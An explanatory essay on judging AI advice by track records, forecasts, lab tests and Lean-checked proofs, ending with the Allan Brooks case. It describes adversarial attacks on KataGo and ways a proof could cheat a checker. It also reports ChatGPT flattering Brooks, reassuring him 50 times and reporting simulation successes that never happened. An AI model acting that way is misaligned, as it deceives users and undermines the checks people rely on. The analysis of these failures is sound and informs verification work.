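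One concept involved provoking a small weakness long before exploiting it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stands better because that pawn has moved, but would be lost if it hadn't.

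Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the experiment. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
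| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, though one of them by only a single puzzle. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls is less decisive. If studying had no effect, and rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 scores that changed would rise about 5% of the time.

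The study had no control group. The researchers acknowledge that grandmasters who had just seen a dozen surprising solutions may have started looking for surprising moves in general. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated puzzles before taking the same test. The researchers did make this comparison with their AI student, which improved much less when trained on random positions.

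Another limit is that the experiment treated AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers, so a grandmaster who learned to predict them would score higher even where AlphaZero was wrong. Playing out the grandmasters' chosen moves against a strong opponent would test whether their chess had improved. The scoring could also miss some learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the experiment, notes that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as wrong.

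Still, this is one of the few experiments in which people tried to learn something that was probably beyond their existing knowledge. A grandmaster who now sees why the pawn matters can calculate the consequences and so check the idea directly, where before the check was indirect. The experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way, because the researchers discarded nearly all the candidates before anyone saw them.

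### How to beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo plays Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched deeply enough to play well above the best human level. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, which can take more than an hour per move.

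The attacker is a poor player, and amateurs beat it easily. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. For most of such a game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. People had been using KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this weakness before.

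Comparing programs might not have exposed the weakness either. People have since used the same trick to beat other leading programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so several programs could all have rated a doomed ring as safe.

The weakness was also hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences.

| Defence | What happened |
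|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added positions with rings to its training | The original attacker stopped winning, but a retrained one won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with deep search |
| Nine rounds of training against an attacker that also kept improving | A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at a lower search setting |
| A different kind of neural network | It lost to the same type of attack |

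The new attacks were mostly variations on the ring. The variations look alike to people, who find them about equally easy to stop, but each defended program had learned to stop only the versions it had encountered.

KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. Lantz, in *go lives*, reports that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat it two games to one in 2026, but with a two-stone handicap, which is worth roughly one extra move. Not all problems outside ordinary play come from an opponent. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that modern programs all failed on one famous Go problem, so the author began training KataGo on that problem specifically.

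A record applies only to conditions like those in which the program earned it. If a program wins 1,000 ordinary games in a row, its chance of losing an ordinary game is probably below 0.3%, because a program that lost more often would have less than a 5% chance of such a run (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). That calculation assumes the next game comes from the same pool as the first thousand, so it no longer applies once an opponent chooses the positions.

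Although nobody is trying to trick the water authority's AI, the authority could accidentally use it in conditions that the AI's track record doesn't cover. It might replace iron pipes with plastic ones, or ask the AI to search a million possible pump schedules for the one with the fewest predicted bursts. Such a search favours schedules whose bursts the AI underestimates, much as the attacker searched for positions that KataGo misjudged.

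AlphaGo's move 37 and KataGo's failure to save ring-shaped groups of stones from capture present an onlooker with the same problem, because each time a program with an outstanding record did something that looked wrong to people who know the game. The experts were wrong about move 37 and right about KataGo. A program's record is a reason to trust it in an ordinary position, but it's much weaker evidence in a strange one, where a superhuman insight may well occur.

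### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters can build a record too, although each result takes longer to arrive. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster who wants a low score should report what they believe. The other term depends only on the event, so nobody can expect to score better than 0.21 on events with a 70% chance, however much they know.

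Scores on different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare. If pipes burst in 10% of districts each winter, someone who forecasts 10% for every district will score about 0.09. This is much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, even though the forecaster has shown no knowledge of which districts are at risk. The AI's list has to beat this simple forecast on the same districts.

Small differences in skill also take many questions to detect. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, the AI says 70%, and a panel of experts says 60%. The AI's squared error is 0.07 lower than the panel's when the event happens and 0.13 higher when it doesn't, so its average advantage is 0.01. That advantage would reach twice its standard error after about 340 unrelated questions. Forecasts for ten districts hit by the same frost would count as far fewer than ten unrelated questions.

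ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with people on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) had an adjusted Brier score of about 0.08, where lower is better, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had a score of about 0.10. Developers have since released much stronger models, so that gap may have closed. A model that outperforms superforecasters on elections and prices would still need to be tested separately on other subjects, such as pipes.

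### The luckiest of a thousand advisers

A perfect record may be luck if enough advisers were competing. An adviser who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. Among 1,000 such advisers, about one on average will have a perfect record, and there is a 62% chance that at least one will. An adviser who got a perfect record by guessing still has only a 50% chance of getting the next question right.

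Now suppose that one of the 1,000 is right 90% of the time. This adviser has a 35% chance of answering all ten correctly (0.9¹⁰), which gives a perfect record a likelihood ratio of about 357. Because the odds started at 999 to 1 against, an adviser with a perfect record has only about a 26% chance of being the genuine one. If the odds had started even, that chance would be over 99%.

If the test had twenty questions instead, the chance would be about 99%. But the genuine adviser would get a perfect score only 12% of the time, so it's better to ask many more questions and allow some mistakes.

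One person can create a thousand AI advisers in an afternoon by varying the instructions given to a single model. A company that sells forecasts can then show customers only the version with the best record. To judge that record, a customer needs to know how many versions the company tried. Alternatively, the customer can ask for new forecasts from the chosen version and judge it only on those.

### Research ideas before and after the work

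Research has no final score, and experts often judge ideas by reading them. In an experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang's group, experts rated AI ideas for research on language models above ideas from other experts. The group's later paper, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested whether those ideas worked.

Forty-three recruited researchers each received a random idea from a topic they had chosen. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers didn't know which kind they had. They could adjust details such as the choice of data but couldn't change the central method. Each spent an average of about 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

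| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 for human ones, and the AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. The AI ideas began 0.79 points ahead overall and finished 0.56 points behind. The initial lead was statistically significant, but the final deficit wasn't when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The study therefore gives good evidence that the AI ideas' advantage on paper disappeared, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than the human ideas.

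Scores before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases. AI ideas that were rated more exciting at first tended to be rated slightly less exciting afterwards. Experts who could understand the proposals were still poor at predicting how they would turn out, so a reader who can't follow a proposal has little reason to trust their impression of it.

The researchers dropped one idea because it was so vague that the person assigned to carry it out would have had to invent the method. It may have been the emptiest idea in the experiment, but it has no score, because an outcome test can only reject claims that are specific enough to try.

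Another study suggests why some ideas look better than they are. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge who read only the text preferred the untested version, and letting the judge look up other papers didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites might have worked better, but a rewrite can also look better because it leaves out the awkward details that a real project acquires when an experiment fails.

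AI ideas also follow a narrower pattern than human ones. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the ideas in the papers. Connecting two respected methods is an easy way to make an idea sound promising. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the ideas worked, and the comparison favours people because published papers leave out ideas that researchers tried and abandoned.

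Asking the AI to choose the best idea may not help. Goel and colleagues found that models tend to favour answers from models similar to themselves, so an AI might also prefer its own ideas to better human ones. Researchers could test for this with ideas whose results they already know.

### Designs tested in the laboratory

Laboratory tests can be much quicker than research projects. Suppose a language model designs new proteins to attach to a particular target, and 11% of them do in the laboratory.

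A source that is wrong 89% of the time can still be very useful to a laboratory that can test many designs at once, though it would be useless to a patient who has to choose one treatment. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). The laboratory doesn't need to know in advance which design will bind, or to understand why it works.

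Whether an 11% success rate would be impressive depends on how often other methods succeed with the same target. A protein chosen at random would almost never bind, while designs from a good specialised program might bind often. If specialised programs helped to choose the candidates, the figure would measure the whole procedure, not the language model alone. Binding is only an early step towards a medicine, which must also be safe and have the intended effect in the body.

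Researchers can also test an AI on a discovery they have already made. Hassabis describes an AI system that reached the same hypothesis about antibiotic resistance that scientists at Imperial College London had spent years developing and confirming in experiments. The match is striking, but it is one example chosen by the system's developer. To judge the system's next hypothesis, a reader would need to know how many of its other hypotheses failed.

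### What a result leaves open

When a protein binds or a pump schedule works, the result is better evidence for the AI's design than for its explanation, since the AI may have invented the explanation afterwards. AlphaGo gave no explanation for move 37. Players have since worked out reasons the move was good, but AlphaGo's win doesn't show that it chose the move for those reasons.

A bad result can be just as ambiguous. Advice with an 80% chance of working will fail one time in five, even if it was the best available. It may also have been carried out badly. Reviewers in Si's study gave the projects only about 6.5 out of 10 for how faithfully they followed the original ideas. The score was almost the same for human and AI ideas, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between them, but some good ideas may still have failed because they were carried out badly.

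An outcome also has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. A program can replay the position before move 37 many times, but a city can't repeat a winter to try a different schedule, and a mild winter can make a bad schedule look good. For bursts, the city can get a fair comparison by changing the schedule in a randomly chosen half of its districts. This doesn't work for a decision that affects the whole city at once, such as whether to build a new reservoir.

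### When results are slow or expensive

Slow and expensive tests produce few results, which luck can easily dominate. The replay test of move 37 would need about 1,600 games, which a computer can play on its own. One person working full time would need about 80 years to complete 1,600 research projects at 103 hours each. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, their 43 projects and the reviews cost about $123,000, excluding computing, and the researchers still couldn't tell whether human or AI ideas were better in the end.

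The adviser may have changed by the time results arrive. Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times, so the study is better evidence of how hard it is to judge ideas by their text than of how good current models' ideas are. The user may also have acted on much more advice by then. For example, an authority that waits five years to learn whether a reservoir was a good idea might approve several more in the meantime.

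People who can't wait for the outcome usually rely on a faster judgement, such as an expert's opinion or another model's rating. But the outcome was supposed to test those judgements, and an AI trained on them may learn to say whatever wins approval.

A stronger test can settle a question sooner than repeating a weak one. Suppose the water authority again gives the pressure-wave theory a 20% chance of being true. If each winter tests the theory with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it must pass nine winters in a row to reach 90%. If the ratio is 18, passing two winters raises it to about 99%. Both probabilities assume that the winters are conditionally independent, and they would be too high if the test had the same flaw every year.

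The authority could also look for an effect that appears sooner. If abrupt pump starts cause pressure waves, sensors should record smaller spikes on the first night that the pumps start gradually. Smaller spikes would support only part of the theory, because the spikes from abrupt starts might still be too weak to break a pipe. But if the sensors recorded no spikes even with abrupt starts, the engineers would have good reason to doubt the theory before the first winter.

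## The Riemann hypothesis and proofs that computers check but people cannot follow

A water authority may wait a whole winter to learn whether an AI's advice works. A mathematical proof can be tested faster, because a computer can check every step even if no person can follow it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code, with no readable paper. Mathematicians confirmed it the next day, although nobody had read it through.

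Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It is about prime numbers, which seem to turn up at random. As Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains, it means that they still keep close to an expected pattern. For example, a standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards the formula's error is less than

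√x × ln x / (8π)

When x is a million, this limit is about 550 and the actual error is 130. A proof of the hypothesis shows that the limit holds for every x, which counting primes could never do. Alpöge also proved the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, which gives similar limits for particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7.

Claude had human help. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes guiding the work towards a promising approach before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

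### How a computer checks a proof

Alpöge and Claude wrote the proof in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A small example shows what such a check involves. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Two rules define addition:

a + 0 = a

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

Suppose someone wants to prove that 0 + n = n for every n. The first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + n = n holds for some number n, then the second rule gives 0 + S(n) = S(0 + n) = S(n), so it also holds for the next number. A further rule, induction, lets us conclude that it holds for all numbers. To check this proof, a program only has to confirm that each line follows from a rule or an earlier line. It doesn't have to find the proof or understand it.

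In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) describes the kernel as the part people have to trust, and the proofs it checks as ones that can come from an untrusted source. The skill and honesty of whoever wrote the proof therefore don't matter. The kernel checks every step, whereas the judge of a debate can check only a few steps of a long argument.

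Proofs can also build on earlier ones. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Lean's kernel has already checked these theorems, so a new proof can cite them without repeating their proofs.

Most other checks become less reliable when an AI is trained to pass them or its outputs are selected for passing. But a sound kernel, the part of a proof checker that verifies each step, rejects every invalid proof no matter how many the AI submits. The AI would have to find a loophole to get an invalid proof accepted, so people checking its proof need to look for loopholes rather than read the proof.

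### Closing the loopholes

The simplest way to cheat is to assume the answer. A Lean author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains, or add the desired theorem as an *axiom*, a statement accepted without proof. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, and any use of "sorry" shows up in the same list. Nearly all of Mathlib relies on the same three standard axioms, so anything else on the list would be suspicious.

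The kernel itself might contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. Developers guard against it by running several checkers written by different people, because these checkers are unlikely to all contain the same bug. This again assumes conditional independence, which is more plausible for these checkers than for language models trained on the same texts.

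Separate checkers would still share any flaw in the logic that Lean uses. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory, which most mathematicians already rely on, is sound.

Alpöge's proof went through all of these checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed, certified the proof of the original hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) separately checked the five theorems that cover both versions.

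| Possible problem | How people checked for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code proves some other theorem | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis | The statements match |
| The code is incomplete or broken | Dozens of people compiled it; Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files | No errors |
| The proof assumes something extra | Rubinstein listed its axioms | Only the three standard ones |
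| A bug in the kernel lets a false step through | Several other checkers examined the proof | All accepted it |
| Malicious code interferes with the checking | The checkers read an exported copy that contains no running code | All accepted it |

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat these checks, so nobody has to take Anthropic's word for a result that benefits the company.

### A formal statement that means less than it seems to

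A person still has to read the statement of the theorem, because the kernel doesn't check whether it means what its author intended. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines. It concerns the zeta function, which Riemann connected with the primes. In words, if zeta is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Specialists in Lean and number theory have carefully checked this statement and the definitions behind it.

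A single wrong symbol can make a statement trivial. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A correct formal version is

for every n there is a p such that p > n **and** p and p + 2 are both prime

Now suppose that an AI writes instead

for every n there is a p such that **if** p > n, **then** p and p + 2 are both prime

This looks similar, but anyone can prove it in one line by choosing p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than n, the condition is false, and logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, and a reader who saw only the label "twin prime conjecture, checked in Lean" would believe that someone had proved something about primes.

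Making a formal statement too strong by mistake is less dangerous than making it too weak. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all whole numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean these numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system, so the mistake would come to light when every attempt failed. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the real one, so failed attempts would not reveal the mistake.

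Buzzard found a different kind of mismatch in the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 cases it didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, so this wasn't deception, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about one time in eight.

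Some statements are too long to check at a glance. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones.

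Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that this statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors, since a list that left out a group would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. It isn't evidence against a definition that is too broad, because a list that accidentally allowed every group would make the theorem trivial. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalizing all of mathematics in a hurry could do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library would affect every theorem that used it.

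A reader is usually more likely to be misled by the theorem's statement than by its proof. Suppose the chance that every checker accepts a false proof is one in a million, and the chance that the statement doesn't mean what the reader thinks is one in a hundred. The risk of being misled is then about 1%, and another checker would hardly reduce it. A second mathematician who read the definitions and caught half of the remaining errors would cut it to about 0.5%.

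### Does a proof have to be understood?

Philosophers and mathematicians disagree about how much was gained. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and learn from. They think proofs are special because a mathematician can in principle check one without trusting anyone else. Someone who accepts 17 million lines without reading them has to trust the software and the people who built it.

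De Toffoli and Duede are right that relying on a checker differs from following an argument, but it also differs from taking someone's word, because a sceptic can run a different checker or write one. Being readable doesn't make a proof correct. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, which other mathematicians find over time. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that on the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

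Knowing that the hypothesis is true is useful even without knowing why. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and all of these now hold without the "if". For example, work by Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed that if the generalized hypothesis is true, repeating a quick test with every value up to 2(ln n)² will expose any composite number n. A 100-digit number needs at most about 106,000 of these tests, and if it passes them all, it is certainly prime. Mathematicians already had other ways to be certain, but this method now needs no unproved assumption, and people can use it without understanding Alpöge's proof.

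Mathematicians don't yet have an explanation for the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". An explanation might show which other problems the method could solve, or why the primes keep so close to their pattern. Length alone isn't the obstacle. *FLT* (Xena, 2026) describes how Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September followed a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. That formal proof has 13 million lines, but mathematicians had already understood the argument for decades, whereas the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before they understood why it was true.

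People already disagreed about whether understanding a proof should come before accepting it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) is an essay about OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It argues that mathematicians should wait for an explanation before accepting a result. It also reports the opposing view of the mathematician Scott Armstrong, that people will still come to understand such proofs, but after accepting them rather than before. Another critic asked why an AI that can prove theorems should remain unable to explain them.

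### From 17 million lines to a readable argument

Early progress partly supports Armstrong's view. On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a version of the Riemann proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five theorems and that six checkers accept it.

Alpöge had said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, put the real length at about 60,000 pages, and said that most of the material was probably unnecessary. So although people cannot currently follow the proof, its length is weak evidence of how deep its ideas are.

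AI proofs may also be hard to read because models write them differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of the theorems in Euclid's *Elements*, the Greek geometry textbook. Separate AI runs relied on much the same earlier results, and their choices were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in human proofs. The theorems are more than 2,000 years old and people understand them well, so an unfamiliar style doesn't by itself indicate superhuman insight.

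Even a shorter proof still has to be explained. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the original proof with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The unfinished guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, and that inequality from thirteen further statements, but it doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen. The formal proof itself is complete. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the ideas from it.

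The kernel's check of a proof doesn't cover such guides. An AI can write a fluent but invented account of why a correct proof works, just as Claude described the schoolbook method for adding 36 and 59 when it had used a different one. Readers can partly test an account by stating its key steps formally and having the kernel check them. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a mathematics book produced with AI, similarly suggests that people simplify an argument and use AI to test each shortcut against the full proof. The book also labels how far each result has been checked, since Lean covers only two of its four main theorems. Even correct key steps may not convey the main idea, so the better test is whether someone who has studied the guide can use it to solve a new problem.

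### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

The mathematician Terence Tao anticipated this situation three months before Alpöge's announcement. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes five stages by which a solved problem becomes part of mathematics. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then *digest* it, absorbing it and using it in their own work. Finally, the result enters the standard theory, often with a better proof than the original.

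Tao argues that when proofs were hard to find, mathematicians could reward whoever found one first and rely on the other stages to follow. A person who spent years on a problem usually understood the solution, developed new techniques and taught them to students. AI can produce and verify proofs faster than people can absorb them, so a problem can be solved without these other benefits. By Goodhart's law, if mathematicians kept rewarding the number of problems solved, they would get many solved problems and less understanding. Tao wants them to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, reviewing and organising results.

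Clearer writing alone won't solve this. Tao thinks an AI's exposition can be too smooth, describing routine and difficult steps in the same easy tone. Human authors tend to leave signs of struggle, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. A polished explanation can therefore be easy to read but hard to learn from, much like explanations that give people an illusion of understanding.

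Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it. Tao is describing what mathematicians should value, and he does not deny that formal checking establishes truth. His standard suits a researcher who wants to build on the ideas in a proof, but it is stricter than necessary for someone who only needs to know whether a large number is prime.

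### Which advice can take this form

A computer can check advice in this way if the question has an exact formal statement, as much of mathematics does. Lean is also used to verify software and computer hardware. An engineer writes a precise description of what the product must do, and an AI can then supply the product with a proof that it meets the description. People can then know that an AI-designed program meets the description without understanding how it works.

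The description of what a program must do can be too weak, just as a mathematical statement can. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of customers and requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The company also has to require that the output contain exactly the customers in the input. It can catch such gaps by testing the description on a few deliberately useless programs before it asks for a proof.

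The water authority faces a larger gap, between its pipes and any formal model of them. When the speed of the water in a pipe changes suddenly, engineers estimate the rise in pressure as

pressure rise = density of water × speed of the pressure wave × change in water speed

With a density of 1,000 kg/m³, a wave speed of 1,200 m/s and a change in flow speed of 0.5 m/s, the pressure rises by 600,000 pascals, or 6 bar. A pipe normally at 5 bar would reach 11 bar. If a new schedule halves the change in speed, the pipe would reach 8 bar. An AI could prove that no pipe in the authority's model would exceed a safe limit of 10 bar under this schedule, and the kernel could check the proof for thousands of pipes.

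The theorem would still be true if a corroded pipe burst at 7 bar, or if two pressure waves met at a junction that the model had left out. The engineers can't learn the strength of a buried pipe from a proof, so they have to dig up samples, measure pressures and decide which simplifications are safe. The proof shortens the list of things they need to check, because if every assumption is right, the conclusion must be right. This helps most when they can understand and test each assumption, even if they can't follow the proof itself.

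They also have to decide what they want. Suppose one schedule costs $100,000 a year more in electricity than another and prevents four bursts. If the authority values preventing a burst at $20,000, the cheaper schedule is better, and at $30,000 the more expensive one is. An AI could prove either conclusion, depending on the figure it received. Someone still has to choose the figure, which includes deciding how much it matters when a hospital or a street of houses loses water for a day.

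## Case reports of empty ideas accepted as discoveries

A proof assistant can confirm an AI's mathematics even if nobody can follow it. Most people who discuss an idea with a chatbot have no such tool, and some have come to believe that an empty idea was a great discovery. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, gave journalists his whole conversation with ChatGPT. The transcript shows in unusual detail which checks he tried and why they didn't expose the error for three weeks.

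### Three weeks with a new mathematics

In May 2025 Brooks, then 47, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video about it with his eight-year-old son. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by DT Next, reports that over 21 days and about 300 hours, Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Together they produced "chronoarithmics", a theory in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT told him that the theory could break the encryption protecting the world's payments, and he tried to warn the authorities.

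The newspaper asked Terence Tao whether the ideas had any merit. Neither the formulas nor the programs persuaded Tao, who said they mixed the precise technical meanings of words with their informal ones. The result looks like mathematics to anyone except a mathematician, who would quickly notice the problem.

Brooks doubted the theory throughout. He pointed out that he hadn't finished high school, and he asked for a reality check more than 50 times. ChatGPT reassured him every time. When he asked on 13 May whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it answered that he was "deep in the woods of something real".

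### Why the checks passed

Each of the fifty reassurances depended on the same conversation, so together they were weaker evidence than their number suggests. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in the scene. By then the conversation was about a revolutionary discovery. OpenAI had also recently let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier chats, so even a new chat didn't necessarily start afresh.

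Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT guided him through running programs and reported that one simulation had cracked industry-standard encryption. It had begun by writing real programs, but when these made little progress, it reported successes that hadn't happened. ChatGPT was both writing the tests of its own claims and reporting the results, and Brooks, who had no training in programming, couldn't tell which results were real.

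A coded message from someone else would have been a fairer test, because the sender would have noticed if ChatGPT invented a solution. Brooks nearly had such a test. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, reports that a cryptography expert sent Brooks puzzles to crack with the theory, then stopped responding.

Other people's reactions didn't settle the matter either. Brooks sent screenshots to four friends, who were enthusiastic, but they were reacting to ChatGPT's account of the idea. He wrote to security agencies and cryptographers and heard almost nothing. ChatGPT told him they were silent because his findings were so serious. But experts rarely answer strangers who say they have broken modern encryption, so silence was about equally likely whether or not he was right (a likelihood ratio close to 1). When his brother worried that he was having delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT wrote a long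 explanation of why he wasn't.

### The question that ended the belief

Brooks consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, in mid-May. According to Milton, it replied that if chronoarithmics were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein. The reply left open whether the theory was viable, but someone in his situation could easily take it as support.

On 24 May Brooks tried again, having realised that his earlier questions had been leading. In a new chat, he described the theory as a hypothetical case and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was right at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he passed replies between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT admitted that the results were not real.

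The Times reporters later tested whether other models would have done better than ChatGPT. They gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short excerpts from the conversation and asked each for the next reply.

| Model | What it received | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The continuing conversation | Reassurance, more than 50 times |
| Gemini, mid-May | The theory, with leading questions | Praise, if the theory was viable |
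| Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the reporters' test | Fewer than 20 messages from the conversation | Much the same as ChatGPT's |
| Gemini, 24 May | A neutral description in a new chat | Almost certainly false |

Switching to another company's model was therefore not enough. Brooks got the useful answer when the model had neither the earlier conversation nor a hint about which answer he hoped for. ChatGPT might have given the same answer under those conditions, with its memory switched off.

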